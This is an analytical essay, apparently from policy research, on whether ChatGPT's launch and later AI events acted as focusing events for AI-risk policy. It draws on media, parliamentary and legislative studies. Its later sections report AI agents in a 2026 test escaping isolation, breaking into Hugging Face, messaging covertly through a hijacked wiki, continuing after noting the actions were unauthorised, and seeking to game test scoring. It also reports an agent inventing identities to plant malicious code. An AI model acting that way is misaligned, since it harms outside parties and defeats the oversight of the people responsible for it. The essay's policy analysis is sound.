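ChatGPT easily meets two of Birkland's conditions, rarity and simultaneous knowledge. Companies often release AI products, but no earlier one had reached so many people so quickly. Although specialists had used similar models since 2020, most legislators heard about ChatGPT when everyone else did.

The launch was also sudden for nearly everyone outside OpenAI. But OpenAI chose the date, and Birkland puts events that are created on purpose in a separate class. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez et al., 2025) describes the launch as a carefully staged media event, comparable to Apple's product presentations. That probably overstates the planning, since OpenAI called ChatGPT a "research preview" and some of its staff later told *MIT Technology Review* that the response had surprised them.

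The case for calling ChatGPT a focusing event is weakest on harm. A focusing event need only reveal the possibility of future harm, and ChatGPT did that for some harms to identifiable communities. Teachers could see at once that pupils would use it to write essays, and New York City blocked it in its schools in January 2023. Writers could see a threat to their income. ChatGPT revealed the possibility of a catastrophe less directly. A chatbot that wrote passable essays and made up facts showed that the technology was improving fast, but somebody still had to argue that this could lead to humans losing control of it. A catastrophe would also threaten everybody, so the harm would not be concentrated in one community.

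ChatGPT's launch was not a focusing event for catastrophic AI risk on a strict reading of Birkland. It does fit Kingdon's older, looser list, and ChatGPT resembles his example of the CAT scanner, another impressive machine that became a symbol. Rauchfleisch and colleagues go further and cite Birkland himself to support counting product launches as focusing events. They reason that impressive feats draw attention to a technology's potential, just as accidents draw attention to its risks.

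Researchers who call ChatGPT a focusing event chose it because they already knew how much attention it had received. Birkland's conditions were meant to prevent this circularity. Other launches went differently. Two weeks before ChatGPT, Meta put Galactica, a language model for scientific writing, on the web and took it down after three days because it invented facts and references. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E had also drawn much less discussion. Rauchfleisch and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT did better because more jobs involve text than pictures, because readers struggle to tell its text from a person's, and because Microsoft backed it. Microsoft's backing cannot explain the attention ChatGPT got in its first weeks, since Microsoft did not put the technology into its search engine until February 2023. A fairer test would start with every public AI launch of 2022 and then measure the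 attention each one got.

### Who gains from a launch

In *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024) treat ChatGPT and the spread of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) as a focusing event that further concentrated power in the largest technology companies.

Khanal and colleagues use Kingdon's three streams of problems, proposals and politics, which he thought ran largely independently. They think the biggest technology companies now act in all three. The companies hire leading researchers and pay for academic work and journalism, which affects who defines the problem. They own much of the digital infrastructure that governments rely on, so a solution that uses their products looks cheap and feasible to officials. They also lobby, fund politicians and hire former officials. If the same few companies help define a problem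 and supply its solution, the policy adopted when a window opens is likely to suit them.

After ChatGPT's release, the companies that had built the technology gained influence, because officials wanted to understand it and often to use it. Birkland expected a disaster to have nearly the opposite effect, drawing unwelcome attention to the people who had been managing the problem.

Most of the channels in this account existed well before 2022, however, so they are not enough to show that generative AI sped anything up. Showing that would require comparing the companies' influence before and after the launch. *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2026) developed the argument into an ideal type, a simplified model to compare real companies with. Taeihagh had expected more clashes between companies and governments than he found, according to *Big Tech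 doesn't just build the tools, it shapes the rules*, an August 2026 article from the National University of Singapore. He described the relationship as moving towards "symbiosis", but said a public backlash could still stop the companies from getting their way.

The strict definition is more useful for thinking about AI risk. A launch can put AI on an agenda, but people who call it a focusing event may expect it to weaken the companies responsible, as an oil spill would, and ChatGPT's launch did not do that.

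### How the discussion changed in the first two months

The studies of what people wrote and said after the launch cover different periods, which matters because a great deal happened in the following year. Only Rauchfleisch and colleagues looked at the launch more or less by itself. They collected 3.8 million tweets mentioning ChatGPT, posted by 1.6 million users between launch day and February 1, 2023. They then used a later OpenAI model to classify each tweet's attitude to ChatGPT and to infer users' countries and occupations from their profiles. In a manual check, 87 percent of the attitude classifications were correct.

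About 51 percent of the tweets were neutral and 31 percent positive, which leaves roughly 18 percent negative. The number of tweets fell in mid-December and rose again in January, when news came of Microsoft's investment and a paid version. Attention to a hurricane, by contrast, mostly disappears within days.

Users in jobs that need programming skills tended to join the discussion early. Those in jobs that need a lot of writing joined later and were less likely to be positive. On December 10 a man described publishing a children's book with the help of ChatGPT and other AI tools, and writers, editors and art directors responded angrily. Rauchfleisch and colleagues conclude that the discussion became more critical because sceptics joined it, not because early enthusiasts changed their minds. Their main evidence is a regression in which people who joined later were less positive on average.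 This fits their explanation, but following the same early users over time would test it more directly.

The pattern resembles issue expansion, with discussion spreading from a small group of enthusiasts to people who had something to lose. These people feared mostly for their work and for artistic standards, so the more negative tone over these two months is weak evidence of concern about catastrophe.

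### News coverage over a full year

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared news coverage of AI in the six months before ChatGPT's launch with coverage in the six months after. They used 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites that don't require a subscription. A program labelled 49,120 sentences about AI with semantic frames, which are the kinds of situation that words evoke. For example, "warn" evokes the Warning frame, which includes a speaker and a topic. The researchers selected the frames related to danger, and two researchers read a random sample of 400 sentences containing those frames. The table gives both readers' figures where they differ.

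| Measure | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Articles about AI per month | 132 | 842 |
| Articles with at least one danger frame | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger frames as a share of all frames | 1.76% | 2.19% |
| Sampled danger sentences in which AI was the source of danger | 31–35% | 64–67.5% |
| Sampled danger sentences with a very broad or unspecified threat from AI | 13–16% | 28–30.5% |
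| Articles mentioning artificial general intelligence | about 1.9% | about 1.9% |

Coverage rose to just over six times its previous level, though the paper's abstract reports a tenfold increase. Danger also became more prominent in the coverage. Before the launch, a sentence about AI and danger might well describe AI as protection against fraud or disease. Afterwards, such sentences usually described AI as the threat, most often through specific abuses such as fraud and cheating in exams.

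The increase in volume mattered much more than the change in emphasis. The figures imply that the number of articles a month with a danger frame rose from about 50 to about 377. Roughly four-fifths of that increase would have happened even if their share had stayed at 37.7 percent. The pattern is even clearer for artificial general intelligence. Its share hardly moved, but the number of articles mentioning it rose from 15 to 100, so an ordinary reader was much more likely to come across the idea.

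Ryazanov and colleagues found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, so their sample may exaggerate the rise. Only about 1 percent of its Fox News articles predate the launch. The sample also leaves out outlets that require a subscription, including the *New York Times*.

The period ends on May 31, 2023, which is a more important limit for judging the launch. By then OpenAI had released a stronger model, GPT-4, and hundreds of AI scientists and executives had publicly warned of human extinction. The Warning frame became three times as common, and some of that increase must come from that spring's warnings. Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the launch caused the changes in language.

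### Swedish opinion pages

In Sweden, opinion pieces about AI increased from January 2023, two months before the best-known warnings. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) found 318 opinion pieces that mentioned AI in leading newspapers from 2000 to October 2023, of which 74 were really about it. Three researchers divided up the 74 pieces and coded each one's main argument as concerning a short-term risk, a long-term or existential risk, or no risk.

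Thirty-one pieces were about short-term risks such as bias and job losses, 11 were about long-term risks, and 32 were not mainly about risk. Coverage of short-term risks grew most after ChatGPT's launch, and coverage of long-term risks grew less. But one article in February 2023 accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette and called ChatGPT a small step away from artificial general intelligence. The launch therefore gave some writers an occasion to discuss catastrophe before the international campaign began.

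Politicians wrote none of the pieces on long-term risk, and most of their pieces did not discuss risk as a main argument. They wrote either 12 or 14 pieces in all, because the published totals do not match the individual figures. Academics wrote the most, but computer scientists stuck to short-term risks, and one mathematician wrote all four of the long-term pieces from mathematics. With numbers this small, a few prolific authors can produce much of the pattern. Still, Bruinsma and colleagues found little sign that Swedish party politicians had taken up catastrophic risk.

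### Parliaments talked more, in familiar terms

In *When Politicians Talk AI*, Suter, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied speeches from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament and the parliaments of Singapore and Switzerland. According to *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025), they combined BERTopic, software that groups texts with similar meanings, with sorting by two independent coders.

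Discussion of AI surged in all four legislatures after ChatGPT's launch, mainly because of concern about ethics and regulation. But each legislature had its own priorities. American legislators emphasised defence, Singaporean legislators the economy and the workforce, and members of the European Parliament ethical rules. Swiss legislators discussed AI less than the others and concentrated on regulation. Politicians mostly connected ChatGPT to what already concerned them, much as regulators had done with earlier AI accidents.

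The rise in attention lasted longer than attention to most disasters does. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* counted mentions of AI in legislative proceedings in 75 countries and found 1,557 in 2023 and 1,889 in 2024, an increase of 21 percent. The number had been growing since 2016, so ChatGPT did not cause all of the later growth, and a mention may be favourable, hostile or trivial.

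Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer found that the stories politicians told about AI in the European Parliament stayed largely the same from 2020 to 2024, even though ChatGPT arrived in the middle of that period and the Parliament passed the AI Act near the end. In these stories, people can govern AI effectively, and European countries should regulate it together. *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the German internet research institute CAIS, adds that heroes and beneficiaries figured prominently in them.

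In a related study, *Contrasting AI Narratives in Parliaments*, Goldmann hand-coded about 1,400 narratives in 18 documents from the European Parliament and 25 from the Bundestag, the German parliament. The most common narratives in both parliaments were "stories of control", in which AI poses problems that policy can manage. The next most common were optimistic in the European Parliament and pessimistic in the Bundestag. These results are preliminary, and formal documents may change more slowly than speeches because committees negotiate their wording.

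Attention to AI can rise while the narratives about it stay stable. Suter and colleagues show that politicians talked about AI more often, while Goldmann and Plümer looked at the kinds of stories they told about it. A parliament could discuss AI five times as often and still tell the same stories in the same proportions. News coverage of artificial general intelligence followed the same pattern, keeping a steady share of a much larger total.

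There was also a good reason for the European Parliament's stories about AI to stay the same. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's launch. Members of the Parliament had already committed themselves to the view that AI was risky but governable, and ChatGPT could serve as one more example. Their proposals did change, however. The Commission's draft sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use, which suited a hiring tool better than a chatbot with many uses, so in June 2023 the Parliament added duties for the developers of general models. Governments had been discussing such rules before ChatGPT appeared, so the launch was partly a new event that helped an existing proposal. A study of narratives alone would miss this change because the new duties fitted the existing view that AI could be governed.

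### The letters, the testimony and the summit

The launch of ChatGPT drew public attention to AI, but not to the risk of extinction. People brought that risk to public attention in the spring of 2023, when they had a much larger audience than they would have had a year earlier.

In an open letter on March 22, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with extreme risks, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Tens of thousands of people eventually signed it. Researchers at the DAIR Institute, including Timnit Gebru, replied that talk of hypothetical catastrophe distracted people from harm AI was already doing. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the signatories of a much shorter statement, published on May 30, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should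 be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Similar warnings predated ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute had organised a letter on AI safety in 2015, and Schiff found hardly any trace of Stephen Hawking's and Elon Musk's concerns in American policy documents up to 2020. The much larger response in 2023 suggests that ChatGPT helped the warnings get attention. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the technology was much better by 2023 and the people issuing the warnings had changed. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known scientists in the field, left Google that May to speak freely about the danger.

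Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee on May 16. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened the hearing by playing an AI imitation of his own voice reading remarks written by ChatGPT. Unlike the oil industry's witnesses after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Altman discussed the dangers of his own product and proposed a remedy, suggesting that the government license the most powerful models. Two years later, he told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous".

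Britain's government changed direction most visibly. In March 2023 it published a plan to leave AI to existing regulators and avoid rules that might hold back innovation. In May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and in June he announced an international summit on AI safety. Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, attributes the shift to a sense of crisis and to people presenting AI as a threat to humanity. She links that sense of crisis to several generative AI models released in late 2022 and early 2023, not only to ChatGPT.

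The summit took place at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States set up the first AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models. Stanford HAI reports that other countries and the EU pledged more institutes at a second summit in Seoul in May 2024. The declaration was not binding, and Britain still planned not to pass a new law. Governments agreed to much less than they did in the treaties that followed Chernobyl, but they did so without a disaster.

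British policy therefore changed more than the European Parliament's narratives did. Cheung used different methods from Goldmann and Plümer, which may explain part of the contrast. The institutions were also in different positions, since a prime minister can announce a summit within weeks, while the Parliament was halfway through negotiating a long law. Before the launch, *Looking through a policy window* described AI policy as still at the agenda-setting stage, with formal regulation adopted in relatively few countries. A new idea of what the problem was could more easily influence officials who had not yet settled on an approach.

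The launch played a limited part in this sequence. It brought a large audience and probably made the letters and the summit more likely, but the idea that this audience should worry about extinction came from people who had believed it for years and from some influential converts.

### What a launch does that a disaster does not

ChatGPT showed that AI worked, whereas a disaster such as an oil spill shows that something has failed, and hardly anyone wants it repeated. ChatGPT's success made it easier to believe that AI would soon do more. That belief can support a fear of catastrophe, because someone who thinks AI is useless has no reason to fear losing control of it. It can equally support investment or a race with China, and after ChatGPT many politicians wanted their countries to have more AI.

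Launches also create users. Few people have operated an oil tanker or a reactor, but anybody with an internet connection could try ChatGPT and form an opinion of it. Some users make policy. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he used ChatGPT for a "second opinion", and Tavares (2025), in *When Politicians Mistake AI Hype for Strategy*, criticised him for relying on a consumer tool. A minister who has seen a chatbot invent a fact may trust it less, but someone who uses it every day for dull tasks may find the idea of catastrophe far-fetched. Users also stand to lose something if the government restricts the product, whereas the victims of a disaster usually want restrictions.

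The success of ChatGPT also brought more companies into the policy community. *Generative Influence*, a report by Public Citizen, a campaign group that wants stricter rules for AI, found that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington had grown by nearly 170 percent in three years, and the number working on data centres by nearly 500 percent. The count includes lobbyists for non-profits, so not all of the increase comes from industry. A disaster also draws in lobbyists, but most of those on the industry's side come to defend existing products. After ChatGPT, companies could also seek benefits such as government contracts and electricity for data centres.

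### DeepSeek and Claude Mythos Preview

These text studies all end before the best-known later releases, so comparisons with those releases have to rest on what officials did. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025. Within a week its app topped Apple's American download chart. On January 27 the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value because investors feared good models would need fewer of its chips.

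As with ChatGPT, the public could try DeepSeek at once, and most politicians heard about it when everyone else did. President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. Italy's data-protection authority blocked the app, Australia and Taiwan banned it from government devices, and members of Congress proposed a similar ban. These responses dealt with privacy, espionage and competition with China. They had little to do with losing control of AI, although DeepSeek's R1 showed that a company outside the United States could get close to the best American models.

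At the next international summit, in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said that worrying about safety would not win the AI future, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration. DeepSeek was at most a small cause of this. Trump had revoked Biden's main order on AI safety on the day R1 came out, before most Americans had heard of the model. Governments were still working out how to think about AI when ChatGPT came out, but by 2025 the American government already had a view, and R1 fitted it well.

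Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Unlike ChatGPT, it was available only to selected organisations, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Press reports said that the US Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of large banks to discuss the danger.

Mythos Preview comes closer than ChatGPT to meeting Birkland's condition on harm. Anthropic described a specific danger, and one could name the organisations at risk, such as banks with old software. But the company and its partners knew about the model before the public did, and Anthropic chose when to announce it. Attention went largely to cybersecurity, as it had after Anthropic's report on AI-run espionage five months earlier. Restricting access was a sensible precaution, but it meant that most people couldn't test the model themselves and had to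 rely on Anthropic's account and a small number of outside tests.

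## The agent incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Nobody had told the agents to do this. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a code interpreter. Most people had seen earlier AI harms as examples of familiar problems, such as road accidents or discrimination. This attack was harder to see that way because it was a small example of what people who fear advanced AI have long predicted, which is that a system would get around its restrictions and do things its makers don't want.

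### From the attack to Amodei's essay

OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Most of the agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got around both restrictions, shared their findings and, from July 11 to 13, took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that this was probably unauthorised, but continued.

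Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that a system of AI agents had carried out the attack from start to finish, but did not name an attacker. On July 20, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called it one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. That same day, OpenAI traced the attack to its own test. It said so publicly on July 21, in a statement describing an "unprecedented cyber incident" (OpenAI, 2026).

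Other organisations then checked their own tests. On July 30 Anthropic reported that its models had broken out of test environments and reached outside systems three times, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. Meta also reported a breach. Britain's government-funded AI Security Institute found that an agent had invented several human identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. In early September it emerged that OpenAI's agents had also taken over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) says OpenAI seems to have known about the takeover for months.

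OpenAI published a technical report on August 26. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems, published an analysis that OpenAI had requested, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main aim was apparently to learn how OpenAI scored the test so that they could cheat. OpenAI says the agents misunderstood the scoring and gained nothing.

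On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had recently moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, resigned in a post on X, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to make AI systems act as their makers intend, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported the next day that Coxon's post had drawn over 110 million views.

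Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on September 12 that called on AI companies to slow down as their models approach dangerous capabilities. He cited the Hugging Face attack as a major reason. According to The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?*, he thought a more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet within six to twelve months.

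### How well the attack fits the definition

| Condition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Yes | OpenAI chose to run the test, but nobody there chose the attack or its date |
| Relatively rare | Yes in July, less clearly by September | Other organisations soon reported similar incidents |
| Harmful or revealing harm | Yes, mostly by revealing it | The damage was small, but agents had acted without human direction |
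| Concentrated | Yes, narrowly | One company and the developers who use it |
| Known to all at once | Nearly | Congress and the public heard of OpenAI's role together, but OpenAI had seen earlier signs |

The attack is the first strong candidate for a focusing event about loss of control. The Tempe crash also met the five conditions, but it raised questions about road safety. The espionage campaign of 2025 did not involve loss of control, because people directed it.

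The main weakness of these incidents as focusing events is that they did little harm. The agents reached a limited set of internal data and some credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the models it offers to the public. Nobody was hurt, and there was little to photograph. Greg Jensen, the chief investment officer of the hedge fund Bridgewater, thinks governments will do nothing "until the AI starts killing people", as Common Dreams reported in September.

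OpenAI, the company responsible for the attack, pointed out the danger itself, whereas environmental groups had to make the case against the oil industry after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, and wrote that other developers' models would soon have similar abilities.

People could still disagree about what the attack revealed. OpenAI stressed in its first statement that the models were "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal. That could be reassuring, since the agents were not trying to hurt anyone, or alarming, since they attacked a company with no part in the test for something so trivial. Amodei took the second view and compared the agents to a fanatically devoted collective. His reading fits the evidence better, because the usual argument about losing control of AI is that a system could pursue a goal by means its makers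 would forbid, even without malice.

OpenAI announced what it had found within a day, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that the company missed or failed to act on. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The managers who dealt with a related security problem on July 5 did not grasp what this meant, and the tests resumed. As after Chernobyl, what the responsible organisation had known beforehand became a second news story.

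### Why the alarm came in September

The public could not have reacted in the week of the attack, because even OpenAI did not yet know its agents were responsible. But the seven-week delay between OpenAI's admission on July 21 and Coxon's post on September 8 still needs explaining.

Some politicians moved much faster. On July 23, two House members unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down dangerous AI systems (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). By early August, members of both parties had cited the attack in support of legislation. From Birkland's account, one would expect the public to pay attention before the legislature did. Here, a few legislators who already worked on AI took up the event while mainly specialists were following it.

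Journalists disagree about how much the public noticed in July. The Straits Times says that the attack caused widespread alarm about whether companies could control their models. Newsit's *Τζέικομπ Κόξον*, a Greek account of Coxon's resignation, says that none of the year's worrying developments had caught the public's attention on its own, and that Coxon drew attention to them all together. A weekly count of news stories or searches, like the one Pew made for the Deepwater Horizon spill, could show which account is right.

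*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) provides the nearest substitute, a set of view counts. Jan Leike's post on resigning from OpenAI in May 2024, which said that safety had taken a back seat, drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's warning that the world was in peril, made when he left Anthropic in February 2026, drew about a million in 48 hours. Coxon's resignation passed 100 million views within days and 170 million by September 14. His resignation got far more attention than the earlier ones, but the counts do not measure attention to the attack itself, so they cannot establish that it drew little attention in July.

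Lichtenberg's main explanation is that Americans had turned against data centres, a change that several polling and tracking organisations date to February and March 2026. This opposition may well explain why Coxon reached more people than Leike had two years earlier, but it cannot explain the seven weeks, since it already existed in July.

A letter from late July is a better test. In *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. They wrote after OpenAI's admission, and many of them were far more senior than Coxon, but the letter did not set off anything like September's reaction. An attack followed by a warning from insiders was therefore not enough by itself to cause that reaction.

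Coxon's wording probably mattered because it gave people who had half-followed the news about agents a simple account of why that news was important. "Deliberately pacing" is an official's phrase, and most accounts of the attack dealt with test environments and computer security. Coxon said that the technology might kill everyone soon and that its builders knew it. Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, then confirmed that he believed this. Axios compared the effect to hearing from Boeing's head of safety, before takeoff, that the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

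By September the public had also learned of breaches at Anthropic and Meta, the reports of August 26 and the German wiki. Together these looked more like a trend, as Kingdon said air crashes do when they happen close together. Coverage of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill also grew for weeks as the news got worse, but it was heavy from the start, which may not be true of coverage of the agents.

Luck may have played a part as well. Lichtenberg cites the work of Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on availability cascades, in which people find a belief more plausible the more often they hear it, and so more of them repeat it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, and can start from something as minor as who shares a post first. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) points out that Coxon had an exclusive feature in the *Wall Street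 Journal*, and that three well-known advocates of AI regulation shared his post within fifteen minutes. But advocates often try this, and it seldom produces 170 million views.

Congress's calendar explains part of the political delay. In the summer, Democratic Representative Lori Trahan called for hearings "when Congress returns". Senators could not have held a hearing in August even if the public had been very alarmed.

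Most likely, the attack gave people evidence and Coxon told a mass audience what to conclude from it. His resignation was an act of issue expansion rather than a focusing event in Birkland's sense, since he chose its date and it harmed nobody. Whether news of it would have spread as far without the attack is unknown. The closest comparison is Sharma, who resigned from the same company in February, before the attack, with a similar message and reached about a hundredth of the audience. But Sharma was less specific about the danger, and no colleague of Hubinger's rank is known to have confirmed his warning.

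### Sorting the responses

Politicians and companies did a great deal between July and December, some of which they would have done without the incidents. The table groups the main responses by what seems to have prompted them.

| Response | First step | Prompted by |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry into AI companies | Before July 21 | Earlier concerns |
| Google DeepMind chief's proposal for a standards body | July 14 | Earlier concerns |
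| FRONTIER Act on oversight of advanced AI | Draft in June, bill in July | Earlier concerns, with the attack as a new argument |
| AI Kill Switch Act | July 23 | The attack, along with other recent events |
| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Late July | The attack, at least in part |
| Delays and pauses in OpenAI's training | July onwards | The attack and later incidents |
| House bill on security standards for agents | September 3 | The attack |
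| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | By September 9 | Unclear, but probably not Coxon |
| Senator Hawley's inquiry and hearing | September 9 | The attack, with Coxon's warning as support |
| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune's talks on a safety bill | By September 10 | Largely Coxon |
| Amodei's and Altman's calls for a slower pace | September 12 onwards | Both |
| White House accord with six companies | September 29 | Probably both |

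The order of events is easy to get wrong. An official confirmed the FTC's inquiry to Reuters on September 30, in the middle of the alarm, but Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI admitted its role in the attack. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed his standards body two days before Hugging Face disclosed anything.

The FRONTIER Act would require developers of the most advanced models to report incidents and submit to independent audits. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in June. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) says it grew out of a draft published in June. The second account is more likely, because the House numbers bills in order and the FRONTIER Act's number is slightly higher than that of the Kill Switch Act of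 July 23. Either way, the proposal predates the attack. Trahan, its Democratic sponsor, used the new incidents to argue for advancing it, much as advocates of oil-spill legislation had used the *Exxon Valdez*.

Two House members announced their bill on security standards for agents five days before Coxon's post (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). Axios described Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intelligence) the day after the post, too soon for the bill to have been written in response.

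Coxon's effect is clearest in the Senate talks between Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that people who knew about the talks told Semafor that Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motive. Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Anonymous sources in a negotiation have reasons to present it as a response to public feeling, but leading Republicans joined the talks even while their president was rejecting new rules.

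The fastest changes were to the companies' own practices. OpenAI quarantined the model that had driven the attack, delayed some of its largest training runs, isolated its tests more strictly and increased its monitoring. It also traced part of the problem to training that had rewarded agents for cheating. These changes address what went wrong, so they count as event-related learning, but they were voluntary and OpenAI can reverse them. In September, after further incidents, it paused training of its most advanced models.

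The Kill Switch Act does poorly by that standard. It would require companies to be able to shut down their largest systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. Broadband Breakfast points out that an incident would count only if it occurred outside "structured testing", and that the act covers only systems a company offers to others. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test, and OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved, so the act might not cover the attack that prompted it. The FRONTIER Act does better, since it would let the commerce secretary suspend a developer's internal use of a model as well as its release.

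### How advocates widened the issue

Within days of OpenAI's admission, people were citing the attack in support of their own proposals. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the attack proved that AI safety had to be solved in the open, which is also how his company does business. He asked OpenAI to release full records of what the agents had done and to give $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*). Obernolte used the attack to seek more resources for the federal centre that tests AI models.

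Others tried to frame the incident as a question of who should control the technology. Branch (2026) argued in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that it was a "foreseeable governance failure", because OpenAI had chosen what to build, how to test it and which safeguards to leave off. The next day dozens of public interest groups, including Public Citizen, Indivisible and Climate Defenders, asked Congress to investigate. The dispute therefore already reached well beyond AI specialists.

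Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened the Senate's first formal inquiry into the issue. On September 9 he sent Sam Altman a six-page letter with sixteen detailed questions. He relied mostly on METR's findings and accused OpenAI of continuing its tests after it knew that agents were misbehaving. He also cited the new warnings about extinction (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Given the letter's length, he had probably started it before Coxon's post, which then gave him another argument.

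At a hearing on September 30, Hawley proposed making developers pay for damage their agents cause, saying "if you break it, you pay for it". Liability is an old remedy that voters understand, and people can support it whatever they think about extinction risk. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) noted that the position set him against much of his party and the White House. The day before, a legal group had sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. According to Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026), the group asked the court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

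The alarm also reached Europe. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed banning systems that could disempower the state. In Warsaw, campaigners sent about thirty robots to chant for regulation outside the digital ministry, though the campaigners were complaining largely about jobs.

### How others tried to contain it

Hardly anyone disputed that the attack happened. Those who wanted to limit its consequences argued about its cause, China, or the people raising the alarm.

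One explanation was human error. Analysts said that OpenAI had not completely isolated the test, which makes the attack sound like an accident that a better-equipped laboratory would avoid. But this explanation did not always stop people from considering broader restrictions. If the agents escaped because of a company's choices, that can be a reason to regulate the company. Branch also blamed human decisions and concluded that Congress had to constrain those decisions. Techdirt objected that the word "rogue" treats software as a person, but it took researchers' calls for a slowdown seriously.

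OpenAI admitted danger more openly than the oil companies did in 1989, but it still decided much of what outsiders could examine. Researchers from METR and Redwood spent six days at the company and took no payment, but their review mostly covered July 7 to 13 and left out the earlier signs and OpenAI's own investigation. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* describes a letter in which Hawley complained that the researchers could not query the model involved in 95 percent of the attack activity and that OpenAI had redacted important details. Altman declined to appear at the September hearing.

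Some coverage attacked Coxon's independence. Townhall noted that he had worked at Anthropic for less than two months, and that a foundation linked to a major funder of AI-safety work had given him a $20,000 scholarship in 2022. The news site Pirate Wires then reported that a communications firm with clients in AI safety had helped arrange his interviews, although he had denied on Fox News working with third parties. Townhall conceded that its evidence did not disprove his claims, and Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* says the same of the Pirate Wires report. These attacks also had little bearing on Hubinger, who had made much the same claims while still employed at Anthropic.

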